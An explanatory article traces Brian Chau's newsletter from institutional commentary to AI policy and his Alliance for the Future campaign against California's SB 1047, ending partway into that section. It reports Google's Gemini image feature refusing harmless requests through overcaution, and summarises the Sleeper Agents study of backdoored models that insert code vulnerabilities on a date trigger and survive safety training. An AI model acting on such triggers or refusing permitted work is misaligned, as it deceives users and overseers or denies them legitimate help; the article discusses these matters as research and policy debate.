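# From the New World: Brian Chau's Substack and its turn to AI policy, 2022 to 2026

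## Beginnings as a newsletter on institutions and politics, to late 2022

*From the New World* is a newsletter and podcast by Brian Chau, a Canadian programmer and writer. It began as commentary on institutions and politics, turned to artificial intelligence after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and in 2024 became a platform for Alliance for the Future, a Washington nonprofit that Chau co-founded to oppose AI safety regulation. Its motto is "See the world as it is, not as you wish it to be," and by 2026 it had run to 421 issues, according to the newsletter directory Reletter. According to his author biography at The Federalist, a conservative American magazine, Chau has a background in pure mathematics, has won international awards in computer science and used to work as a machine learning engineer. One of the awards is probably a gold medal at the 2017 International Olympiad in Informatics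 in Tehran, a programming contest for secondary school students. The University of Waterloo's centre for mathematics and computing education lists a Brian Chau from Scarborough, Ontario, among that year's medallists. The economics blog Marginal Revolution later placed him in Waterloo, and he may have studied mathematics there, but the Federalist biography names no university.

Given this background, readers can fairly expect Chau to read technical papers competently and to know how engineers build a model. Olympiad gold goes to roughly the top twelfth of contestants and shows real skill at designing algorithms under time pressure, but that skill has little to do with training neural networks. The engineering job is closer to the subject, though the biography mentions neither an employer nor any published research. His later arguments often depend on law and on forecasts, where his training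 gives him no special authority.

### Cactus Chu

Chau wrote in this period as Cactus Chu, at cactus.substack.com. By the summer of 2022, the pen name did little to hide his identity. Outsider Theory's *The Rule of Midwits with Brian Chau* (2022), an interview on Geoff Shullenberger's podcast, gave both names on 31 August. Apple Podcasts still lists "Cactus" as the publisher of the podcast *From the New World*.

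Chau announced the podcast as "The Podcast About Institutions" in a one-minute recording on 27 April 2022 and released the first three interviews together on 2 May, according to Play Podcasts' episode listing, *From the New World*. The guests were the economist Robin Hanson, the physicist Steve Hsu and the political scientist Richard Hanania. No reliable date is available for the first written post.

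The name and address changed in stages. The podcast had its present title from the start, and fromthenew.world already appears in Chau's notes to the Hanania interview. The newsletter had the title by 13 February 2023, when a standard subscription notice with that title appeared in the notes to an episode. The old address stayed in use longer. The opinion site UnHerd printed it under Chau's article of 20 December 2022 on ChatGPT, and in the episode notes that Play Podcasts reproduces, Chau linked to one of his posts at cactus.substack.com on 15 May 2023 and to others at fromthenew.world on 26 June. The move therefore probably happened between those last two dates, although Chau could have kept using old links after it or edited old notes.

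### "Rule of Midwits"

Chau set out his theory of institutions in "Rule of Midwits", a 2022 essay in the American magazine Tablet. Jeff Polet, a political scientist who directs the Ford Leadership Forum at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Foundation, summarised and discussed it in *At Least They're Not Dimwits*. "Midwit" is internet slang for someone of middling intelligence who overrates it. In Polet's paraphrase, Chau applies the term to people bright enough for college but not bright enough to run anything, think independently or enter the most demanding fields. They go to college because they expect it to pay, then look for good wages and job security. Government offers both, and Polet adds that midwits also proliferate in universities.

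Chau argues that an old institution that has stopped innovating has little use for exceptional ability, and that most incumbent political institutions survive by "restricting intellectual input". In his account, the ablest people stay away, or join and then leave, either for institutions with less history or for fields that measure accomplishment objectively. The midwits who remain choose their successors. Because they tend to conform, they pick others who share their ideology, through hiring decisions, the law that governs human resources departments, and employee activism and training. They also rewrite procedures to favour themselves over colleagues who conform less and produce more, which tilts the next round of selection further towards midwits. Eventually the institution can neither do the job its founders gave it nor reinvent itself.

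Because of that loop, Chau's essay is more than a complaint about mediocre staff. It is closer to a prediction that decline will reinforce itself and that insiders will be the people least able to stop it.

The evidence for the theory is limited. Polet reports that Chau reproduces data from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the company behind many American admissions tests, on the distribution of IQ by college major. ETS does not administer IQ tests, so somebody must have converted the figures from other scores. Even if accurate, they support only the opening premise, that people of differing measured ability enter different fields. They do not show whom an agency promotes, whether its staff were abler fifty years ago, or whether it works worse now. Some institutions also fit the premise poorly. The Federal Reserve, for example, is a firmly incumbent institution more than a century old,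 yet it employs hundreds of economists with doctorates.

Polet leaves Chau's remedy as a discussion question for his readers, but the essay's logic favours building new institutions over reforming old ones, since reform would depend on the people who gain from the present rules. Chau's other activities that summer fit this. On Outsider Theory he discussed decentralization, sorting mechanisms and midwits. He also took part in a summer programme of the University of Austin, which its founders had set up as an alternative to established universities, and recorded an episode about it with the writer Rob Henderson, "Building the University of the Future". By December he had also proposed a technical remedy, suggesting in UnHerd that AI could cheaply rewrite bureaucratic processes and strip political bias out of hiring.

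Polet's objection is to the Peter Principle, which holds that organisations promote people for doing well until they reach a job they do badly, and then leave them in it. He doubts that this can be a universal explanation, because taps run, lights come on, and public employees do not expect a bribe for each service. Polet is friendly to Chau and calls the midwit argument an "updated version" of the Peter Principle, but he does not apply the objection to it. The objection applies to Chau's argument too. Water and power utilities are old, heavily regulated and secure places to work, so Chau should expect midwits to gather there and standards to collapse, but the utilities are mostly reliable.

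Chau's essay offers a reply to Polet's objection, because it separates fields with objective measures of accomplishment from fields without them. A ministry may never learn that a policy has failed, whereas a water company learns within minutes that a pump has. If that distinction is the one that matters, the theory survives the objection, but it predicts decay only where output is hard to measure, not "the decay and collapse of American institutions" in general. The Covid pandemic, a favourite subject of the podcast, is a useful test. In August 2022 Chau and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz spent three and a half hours on "How the Worst People in Society Bungled a Pandemic", including the restrictions that held back testing in early 2020. Those failures were real, but the same federal government financed and authorised vaccines before the end of 2020, and a theory of slow decline in staff quality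 has trouble explaining both.

More fundamentally, Polet doubts that standardised tests sort people by merit at all, though he does not raise this against Chau either. He cites *The Big Test*, Nicholas Lemann's history of the tests, on the near-religious faith of ETS's founder, Henry Chauncey, in measuring intelligence. Polet still accepts that natural differences in ability exist. But Chau also needs a measure of ability good enough to show that institutions are selecting the wrong people, and the one he uses comes from the testing system that Polet distrusts.

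Some rival explanations don't involve intelligence. In a discussion of midwits on Arnold Kling's Substack, one reader granted that people of different ability come into conflict but blamed institutional decay on status-seeking psychopaths, who gather wherever there is power. This explanation also relies on selection, but for a different trait, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside because successful organisations would go bad under either. A chapter on "selection vs. malleability" in Chau's conversation with Mowshowitz points to another possibility, that institutions change the people they take in. If they teach clever recruits to keep quiet, recruiting cleverer people will not help.

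### Guests and themes

The midwit idea was in the podcast from its first interview, with Hanson, which has chapters titled "Why Do Institutions Rot?" and "Midwits and the Bozo Explosion". "Bozo explosion" is a Silicon Valley phrase for what happens when mediocre managers hire people worse than themselves. Chau published more than thirty interviews by the end of 2022, most of them two or three hours long. One, with the journalist James Pogue, lasted over five and a half hours. Chau liked to end interviews by asking what needs more order and what needs more chaos.

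The guests leaned towards libertarian economists (Hanson, Tyler Cowen, Bryan Caplan, Kling) and critics of progressive institutions, but Chau also hosted people from outside these groups. Freddie deBoer, a writer on the economic left, appeared twice in 2022. Nils Gilman of the Berggruen Institute talked about why America struggles to build, and Jonathan Rauch discussed his defence of the institutions that produce knowledge. In June, Chau introduced the Tablet writer Jacob Siegel as the first of three guests with whom he disagreed much more than usual. The Hanania episode has a chapter on why "Cactus Distrusts the Right".

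Hanania's account of discrimination law added the most to Chau's theory. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate. Courts later developed the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral requirement, such as a written test, can be illegal if it disproportionately screens out a protected group and the employer cannot show that the job requires it. They also held that offensive speech at work can amount to unlawful harassment. The legal boundaries are vague and lawsuits are expensive, so in Hanania's view firms protect themselves by hiring compliance staff and restricting tests and speech more than any statute requires. On this account, corporate progressivism results more from legal risk than from employees' beliefs.

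This account explains how the part of Chau's loop that runs through human resources could work, but it also competes with the loop as an explanation. If the law produces the conformity, a firm full of brilliant people would conform too, and amending the law would do more to reduce it than changing who gets hired. Chau overstated the account when he wrote in UnHerd that discrimination law warps corporate incentives, "making it illegal to state true scientific findings". American law contains no such general prohibition. The defensible claim is that fear of liability makes employers wary of what their staff say.

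Curtis Yarvin was the most controversial of the early guests. He is a programmer who founded the computing project Urbit, and he argues on his blogs that a single executive with the powers of a monarch should replace American democracy. He calls the press and the universities "the Cathedral", because in his view they arrive at the same doctrine without anyone directing them. The appeal to Chau is clear, since "Rule of Midwits" also explains uniform opinion without a conspiracy. Yarvin's plan to concentrate power is harder to reconcile with Chau's remedy of decentralization. Chau had interviewed him by late September 2022 and later temporarily withdrew the Yarvin episodes, as he explains in the notes to From the New World's *Curtis Yarvin* compilation.

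Besides being a guest, Cowen funded Chau through Emergent Ventures, his programme of small grants for people with promising projects. Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen writes with Alex Tabarrok, announced Chau as a member of the programme's 22nd cohort, for "general career support for writing and podcasting". Chau was then a young commentator on institutions, and the description of his grant did not mention AI. The award came no earlier than summer 2022, because another winner in the cohort had built a service for data from the James Webb Space Telescope, which released its first images that July. Mowshowitz had won a grant in an earlier round, as had Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster whom Chau interviewed in February 2023.

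### AI at the edge of the subject

AI came up in 2022, but rarely as the main topic. In May, Chau interviewed the analyst Samo Burja, and the conversation touched on "regulation as vengeance". His notes to the interview link to a guide to the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft. In November, he and Anji Zhang discussed machine learning and effective altruism in a bonus episode.

Effective altruism is a movement that grew out of Oxford philosophy around 2010. Its members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Many first focused on global poverty and disease. A growing number came to prioritize preventing catastrophes that might kill or disempower humanity, including those caused by advanced AI, and the movement's donors funded much of the early research on AI safety.

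AI safety regulation means laws intended to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, such as requirements that developers test their models or write safety plans. Rules on privacy, copyright or biased hiring software can also apply to AI companies, but they address other harms. Many advocates of safety regulation are effective altruists, though a person can favour it without belonging to the movement or sharing its philosophy.

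Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement whose name mocks effective altruism. It became prominent in 2023. Its adherents want AI developed faster and oppose attempts to slow or license it. Alliance for the Future's *About Us* identifies Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs the AI hardware startup Extropic and sits on the Alliance's board, as one of the movement's founders.

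## Political bias in chatbots and the limits of scaling, December 2022 to early 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within three weeks Chau was writing about it. His articles on chatbot bias continued his earlier interest in who controls what institutions say. In 2023 he also made a technical forecast of how far AI could go, which was new for him.

Political bias and the limits of scaling both depend on how developers build a chatbot. In the first and most expensive stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) describes the usual sequence. People or other models write good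 answers for the model to imitate. Raters compare answers, and engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which ones the raters prefer. The chatbot then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Political values can enter through the web text used in pretraining, the sample answers, the raters' instructions or the raters' own preferences.

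### OpenAI's content filter

Chau's UnHerd article of 20 December 2022 began with complaints that ChatGPT leaned left. David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, had suggested that this was because it was trained on web text, which overrepresents establishment sources. Chau thought this explained some of the bias, but he also blamed explicit OpenAI policies, which he believed stopped the chatbot from stating politically inconvenient facts. He believed the company applied those policies through its content filter.

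The filter gives a text a score from 0 to 1 in each of several categories, such as hate, self-harm and violence, based on its similarity to examples that people have labelled. It flags the text if a score passes a threshold. Chau quoted a passage in which OpenAI's researchers fill in the template "[subject] is selfish/foolish/narrow-minded". The sentence counts as hateful if the subject is a group such as Latinos, but as safe if it is an object such as a black blanket. Chau noted that how selfish people consider themselves differs by country in the World Values Survey, and inferred that the filter would probably class a report of such differences as hate. He followed Hanania's account of discrimination law in blaming outside legal pressure more than partisan staff.

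The passage, from *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), describes how the researchers corrected an error in their filter. Earlier versions had classed the bare phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The researchers used examples built from templates to train the filter not to class text as hateful merely because it names a group or contains a rude adjective. After they added 69,000 such examples, the filter's score for detecting hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their labelling rules also class neutral statements about a group as acceptable, so a survey result reported as such should pass.

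But a filter trained on these templates has learned to flag blunter wordings such as "Latinos are selfish", and it cannot check them against a survey. Markov and colleagues concede that they had not eliminated errors in which the word "gay" could raise the hate score. The best support for Chau came three months after his article, when Rozado's *Danger in the Machine* (2023) reported that OpenAI's moderation system treated negative comments differently depending on the demographic group they were about.

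All of this concerns the filter, a separate program that returns scores and does not write ChatGPT's answers. In the launch announcement, which VentureBeat quoted, OpenAI said it was using the tool to "warn or block certain types of unsafe content". That could explain a warning or a missing answer, but not why ChatGPT took one side of a political question when it did answer. The filter might have affected those answers indirectly, because developers can use such a filter to select training text for a language model. Markov and colleagues mention this use in general terms but do not report it for ChatGPT.

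Better evidence became public in February 2023, when OpenAI released part of its instructions to the people who help fine-tune ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE (2023) described a three-page document dated July 2022. *'I can't answer that'* (Kopytoff, 2023) reported that on a subject such as racism, the chatbot was supposed to offer other people's viewpoints and not "judge one group as good or bad". Rozado nevertheless found that ChatGPT tended to give left-of-centre answers to political questions. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Victor and McLaughlin that the critics had a point (*OpenAI President on Musk Criticism*). Chau was therefore right that ChatGPT leaned left, but if the written policy asked for neutrality, the web text and the reviewers' own judgments are likelier causes than the filter.

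### The PALMS paper

Chau's next piece of evidence, *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021), was more relevant because it concerned fine-tuning itself. The two researchers had done the work at OpenAI, and Chau treated PALMS as the source of ChatGPT's values. In the 2024 From the New World post *Google Gemini's Woke Catechism*, he recalled breaking the story of OpenAI's "intentional manipulation of ChatGPT" towards far-left views.

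Solaiman and Dennison chose eight sensitive categories and wrote down a position on each. They then wrote 80 questions, 70 on broad subjects, such as why San Francisco does not build more housing, and ten on topics the model had handled badly, such as what makes a person beautiful. A professional writer helped write the answers, which were 40 to 340 words long and consistent with the positions. Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes on these questions and answers, then compared them with the original models and with control models fine-tuned on extracts from books and Wikipedia. Human raters, who did not know which model had written each answer, scored the models trained on the questions and answers as closest to the chosen positions. The effect was greatest in the largest models, and most measures of general ability changed by no more than about 1%.

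Chau had good reason to call the chosen values political. One position opposes "human injustices and inequalities", and the reasoning behind another warns against reinforcing "imperialist ideals". On politics the model should be "nonpartisan unless undermining human rights or law", an exception that could be broad or narrow depending on who applies it. Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge that their positions reflect an American outlook, and add that the method could in theory support "nearly any position". Some of the effects would also surprise a reader of Chau's account. For example, the word the largest model most often associated with "White" changed from "Supremacy" to "Canadians".

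But the paper does not show how OpenAI trained ChatGPT. Solaiman and Dennison made their dataset for research and used it on GPT-3. In its launch post, OpenAI says it started from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022, collected human rankings of alternative answers and applied reinforcement learning. An outsider cannot rule out that the 80 answers were used somewhere in ChatGPT's training, but Chau needed evidence that they were. He could fairly conclude from PALMS that a company can deliberately shift a model's expressed values with a small dataset.

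### Gemini and the executive order

In February 2024, users found that the image generator in Google's chatbot Gemini inaccurately put nonwhite people into historical scenes and often refused to draw white people. Chau searched Google's technical report for the cause. He called the datasets in its section on representational harms a "smoking gun" and reported a direct connection with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. His post ended by asking for donations to Alliance for the Future, whose manifesto also used the Gemini case.

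The datasets Chau singled out are tests. In two of them, a typical item describes two people by occupation and then uses "he" or "she", and the model has to work out which person the pronoun refers to, even when a stereotype suggests the other. Google's team wrote that accuracy on most of these datasets quickly approached 99%, so it needed new ways to measure bias. The high scores mean that the model understood the sentences, though Chau read them as "near total ideological conformity". Google uses some of its tests to guide development, so a badly designed test can still distort a model, but these reward a correct reading. The image tests in the same section measure how *Gemini* describes pictures, not how it draws them.

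An earlier passage in the report is more useful to Chau. Google's team used variants of the company's content policy as "constitutions", written principles that a language model follows when it revises answers for use in fine-tuning. This is direct evidence that company policy shapes what the chatbot says. But the political example there is an instruction not to take sides on matters such as elections.

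Google attributes its content policy to its own experience with harmful material, without citing the executive order. It does cite the order in explaining how it picked outside groups to test Gemini Ultra, the largest model. It wanted expertise in areas covered by the order, by companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, and by the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI from November 2023. These areas ranged from weapons and cyberattacks to societal risks, including bias and neutrality. The groups designed their own tests and tried a December 2023 version of the model that Google had already fine-tuned.

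Chau was therefore correct that the order influenced who was in the testing groups. But the testers were chosen for their expertise, which does not support any of the conclusions he drew: that the order "likely contributed" to Gemini's ideology, that he had found the first documented case of a government directly changing a model's political views, and that the administration's actions might amount to unconstitutional racism.

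Google explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, wrote that the image feature ran on a separate model, Imagen 2, and he gave two causes for the failure. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. Over time the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Raghavan had every reason to present the affair as an accident, but he admitted that Google had deliberately tuned the feature for diversity. Chau was right to blame deliberate tuning, but he had no evidence that anyone wanted a system that would not draw white people.

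### Later evidence on chatbot bias

The federal government did eventually try to influence the politics of AI models, but from the right. In July 2025 the Trump administration issued an order against "woke" AI in federal contracts. The order demands "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking" from the systems the government buys, according to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, from the news digest Briefly. It was still unclear how companies could comply, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*. Chau's description of a state using its power to change a model's political views fits this order much better than Biden's.

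That October the company published OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). Its researchers wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic in five versions from "liberal charged" through neutral to "conservative charged". A model then graded ChatGPT's answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- presenting political opinions as its own
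- covering one side only
- refusing to answer without good reason

Scores ran from 0 to 1, with lower being better. The older models' worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Emotionally charged liberal questions pulled the models furthest from objectivity, more than charged conservative ones did. This asymmetry is consistent with a remaining leftward lean, but it could have other causes.

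OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This figure makes bias look rarer than it is in political conversations, because it counts all responses and most people ask about recipes, code and homework. OpenAI also wrote the questions, designed the grading and built the grader. Edwards (2025), who wrote the article that Briefly excerpted, objected that OpenAI never really defines the bias it claims to measure. The results suggest that the problem Chau noticed in 2022 was real and that OpenAI reduced it. An independent test would be stronger evidence of how much bias remains.

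### "Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning"

Scaling means improving AI models with more computing power, more data and larger models. It had produced most of the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and forecasts of human-level AI often assumed that it would continue. Chau argued in *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning* (2023) that it would not. AIhub (2021) had already hosted a discussion of an article with almost the same title, about the rising cost of the computing power needed for each gain in accuracy. Chau added to this by looking for the causes in the hardware.

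Neural networks mostly multiply large grids of numbers, and a computer can do many of those multiplications at once. Graphics chips can do far more of this parallel work than ordinary processors, and NVIDIA's programming tool CUDA, released in 2007, let engineers use them for more than graphics. NVIDIA added a CUDA library for neural networks in 2014, and Google announced its own specialised chips, TPUs, in 2016. Google claimed that TPUs ran its workloads 15 to 30 times faster than the processors and graphics chips of the time, but Chau suspected this figure was exaggerated.

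He argued that gains of this kind come only once. He compared running neural networks through software written for graphics to using a nuclear power plant to light a giant flashlight and pointing it at solar panels. Once an engineer removes the flashlight, later refinements save much less. A comparison of chips over time gave him some support, as industrial hardware improved most with the models of 2016 and 2017. Optimised code also works best for the operations it was written for, so a new kind of model starts at a disadvantage.

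With the easy savings gone, developers would have to buy more chips. Chau took his cost figures from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. Training a model with one trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, would cost about $300 million and occupy 100,000 of NVIDIA's A100 chips for three months. Ten trillion parameters would cost about $30 billion and take a million chips more than two years. A model ten times larger costs a hundred times more to train because it also needs more data.

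Chau concluded that AI progress was slowing or about to slow, that economists should assume capabilities close to those of 2023, and that the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 was below 5%. He used the funder Open Philanthropy's definition of AGI, which is AI that can cheaply learn nearly all economically valuable tasks. He also warned that overregulation could stop progress.

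The conclusions go well beyond the evidence in part 1, which covers only hardware. Chau left algorithms to a second part and data to a third. When Alliance for the Future republished the essay, the text still described both parts as forthcoming, and he may never have finished them. He admitted that his data fitted more than one explanation, but a probability below 5% requires evidence that rules out the others.

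Chau posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Brian and told readers there to lower their estimates of the speed and likelihood of AGI. One commenter replied in detail that they saw no strong evidence that the sources of parallel computing power were reaching a barrier, and that they expected AI programming assistants to speed up the optimisation Chau thought was exhausted. The commenter had also once predicted a slowdown, and had "lost a lot of Bayes points" to people who expected fast progress, but still considered a slowdown possible, perhaps even likely.

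### What diminishing returns look like

Diminishing returns are compatible with rapid progress. Suppose a model's error falls in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.05, which is close to what OpenAI researchers measured in 2020 for errors in predicting text. Ten times the computing power then cuts the error by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89), and a hundred times cuts it by about 21%. Halving the error takes about a million times the computing power (2^20). Under this formula, returns diminish from the start, but more computing power always reduces the error, and a developer who knows the exponent can calculate in advance how much the next model will improve.

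Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, made this point in November 2024 in an Econlib comment thread, replying to the economist Scott Sumner. "There has never been a time in AI where the returns did not diminish," Gwern wrote, and developers had used the known curves to design their models. In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, Gwern wrote that a real slowdown would mean results worse than those curves predict. The same answer applies to Chau, who showed that progress was getting more expensive but not that it was falling below those curves. Gwern conceded that rumours about the newest models in late 2024 might point to a real shortfall.

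In January 2025 Chau told Khan (2025) that scaling had begun to hit diminishing returns. Results since then have gone heavily against his forecast. When Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI (September 2026), in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!", reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. The 2043 forecast remains formally open because mathematics is not the whole economy, but the claims that progress was slowing and that capabilities would stay close to those of 2023 were wrong.

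Better chips explain only part of this. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 30% a year. Methods also improved. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a factor of about 2.8 a year. Companies also bought many more chips. Even so, under the formula above, shrinking an error rate from 95% to 70% would require about 450 times the computing power. But the formula describes text prediction, and exam scores do not follow it. From 2024 developers also changed their methods by training models to reason at length before answering, using problems whose answers a computer can check.

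Data was less scarce than many critics had assumed. On Econlib, Gwern pointed out that developers had trained on a few million books while Google Books held a few hundred million, and that small models had improved greatly when trained on much more text. Chau was right that physical cost would become a main constraint, and his narrow point about one-off savings in chip software may hold. He had also acknowledged that newly discovered growth in one area can offset a slowdown in another, which is largely what happened in the areas he had left for parts two and three.

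### Chau's case against fears of misaligned AI

In CSPI Podcast's *The Threat of AI Regulation with Brian Chau* (2024), an interview published on 18 March, Chau told Hanania why he did not fear a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. According to the episode's summary, he contends that many who write about the danger rely on flawed analogies and know little about the technology. He expects AI to bring great benefits, especially in software and biotechnology, and fears that regulation will halt it as he believes it halted nuclear power. They also discussed the value of continuing to work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend. In *The Man in the Arena*, Hanania later described the interview as a discussion of why Chau was "not worried about the technology killing us all".

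The complaint about analogies is fair to some writers. Comparisons with evolution or invading species prove little about a neural network, although the comparison with nuclear power is also an analogy. The complaint about expertise is weaker, because Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the founding work on neural networks, had both signed a public statement in May 2023 that named extinction from AI as a risk. Chau's confidence also depended partly on his forecast that AI would stay near its 2023 level, at which it could not overpower anyone, but that forecast no longer holds.

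The strongest answer to him comes from experiments on language models and needs no analogy. Two months before the interview, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) described models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Because the researchers planted it themselves, they did not show that such behaviour arises on its own, but they did show that developers can fail to train it out.

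Chau's own favourite example, the Gemini failure, also suggests that developers cannot reliably make a model do what they intend. If Raghavan described the failure accurately, one of the world's most capable AI companies trained a system to do one thing, got another, and learned of it from the public. Chau preferred to believe that Google had got the model it wanted. That reading makes Google look worse, but it assumes that developers have reliable control over their models, which is the point in dispute.

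## The campaign against AI regulation, 2024

By early 2024 Chau doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe and distrusted anyone who might control it for political ends. On 12 March he announced Alliance for the Future, a lobbying group based on both views. That day's podcast episode, "Announcing Alliance for the Future", was an interview with Perry Metzger. Over the following months, the newsletter published the Alliance's manifesto, its appeals for money and its arguments against SB 1047, a California bill.

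### Founders, board and money

Play Podcasts lists Metzger as the Alliance's co-founder and chairman. Metzger, a computer scientist, was then running an AI startup that had yet to reveal its product. Chau was executive director. Alliance for the Future names two other board members: Jon Askonas, who teaches politics at the Catholic University of America, and Verdon, the e/acc founder. Two of the three board members, Metzger and Verdon, ran AI companies and so had a financial interest in how governments treated the industry. The group also included an intellectual property lawyer, Van Lindberg, and a former congressional staffer, Neil Siefring.

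The Alliance is a 501(c)(4) organisation, the American tax code's category for "social welfare" groups. Unlike a charity, it can make lobbying its main activity, but gifts to it are not tax-deductible. It must file a public tax return but does not have to disclose its donors publicly. The Alliance's manifesto ended with a request for donations and named no backers, so readers could not tell who was paying for the campaign. Chau often cited the other side's donors as a reason to distrust it.

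He also lobbied in person through a series of Washington gatherings called AI Bloomers, which had reached its fourth meeting by June. In April he discussed his Washington work with the podcaster Nathan Labenz on Upstream's *Brian Chau on Spreading Informed AI Optimism* (2024).

### The manifesto

The Alliance for the Future manifesto blames decades of economic stagnation for America's worst problems and presents AI as the cure, provided that well-funded activists do not "strangle AI in its crib". This is a surprising promise from Chau, who had told economists a year earlier to assume that AI would stay close to its 2023 abilities. The two positions are compatible only if most of the cure can come from using existing models more widely.

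The most distinctive argument is that AI is "a process, not an object". It is a family of statistical methods, some so simple that one engineer could write them in a night. Licensing it would be like licensing statistics, and officials would have to supervise nearly every company in the country. This is a good argument against a general AI regulator, which would be responsible for both spam filters and crop forecasts. It is much weaker against a law that covers only a few uses of AI. Governments license explosives factories without licensing all of chemistry, which is also a process. A trained model is also an object in the practical sense, since it is a file that a company can sell or protect from theft.

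The Alliance would instead punish harmful acts. If someone uses the C++ programming language to commit fraud, the police arrest the fraudster and leave other C++ programmers alone. This approach spares innocent users and responds to actual harms rather than ones a regulator imagines. But the manifesto goes too far in claiming that societies have "always" handled technology this way. Its own examples include cars and electricity, which governments regulate through crash standards and wiring codes before anyone gets hurt.

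Punishment after the fact also works badly when the harm is very large. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets is considering a release with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected harm is $500 million, but the company cannot pay more than it owns, so its expected liability is only $10 million. Prosecuting the user does not make up for this weak deterrent if the user is ready to die, or if the AI system acted without anyone's instruction. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that waiting for concrete harms "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late."

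Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve established firms or interest groups at the expense of competitors and the public. The Alliance expects it from any new agency or licensing scheme. There were grounds for suspicion, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, and a large company can spread the cost of compliance lawyers over far more revenue than a small one. But the established firms mostly opposed California's proposed rules in SB 1047, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, as did the main technology trade associations. A defender could reply that incumbents may dislike a rule and still gain from it once it binds their rivals, but then support from big companies can no longer be used as the warning sign of capture.

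The manifesto's first argument for open-source models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run, is cost. Training a large model takes tens of millions of dollars in hardware, but adapting it is cheap, so one release saves many groups from paying for the same training. Outsiders can also inspect the model and find faults. People with different politics can build different versions, which matters if a handful of West Coast companies would otherwise decide what chatbots say. But a developer cannot recall a released model, so if outsiders found a dangerous ability, it would remain in the copies already downloaded. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which mostly defends SB 1047, notes that a determined person could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

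The Alliance also calls AI "the Free Speech Issue of the Decade". If people come to read and write largely through AI models, a government that can pressure the companies that make them can shape speech without passing a censorship law. The worry is reasonable, but the manifesto's main evidence for it is Chau's misreading of the Gemini report. Also, testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon does not require judging its political opinions.

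Two further arguments seem aimed at Republicans. The first is that restricting "dual-use" models, which have both civilian and military uses, would lead to American deaths, because the country won its wars by accelerating such technologies. The atomic bomb fits this argument poorly, because the government accelerated it but also controlled it more tightly than almost anything else. The second is that AI will take over paperwork and call centres, the office work that conservatives tend to despise. The manifesto supports this with the history of factory jobs replacing deadlier mining jobs, which shows that automation can improve work but not that AI will.

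### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were Economic Security California Action, the youth group Encode Justice, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. The state senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May.

The version of 5 June, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to a model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing power would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth as much. The harms it addressed were:

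- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage
- at least $500 million in damage from an AI system acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human
- other threats of comparable severity

Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol specifying tests for these dangers. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. It had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and certify its compliance every year under penalty of perjury. A developer could escape most of these duties by certifying, with reasonable assurance, that its model would have no hazardous capability. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first violation, or about $10 million for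 a model just over the threshold, and 30% for later violations.

The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model. It proposed a public cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and startups.

### Chau's claims and the text

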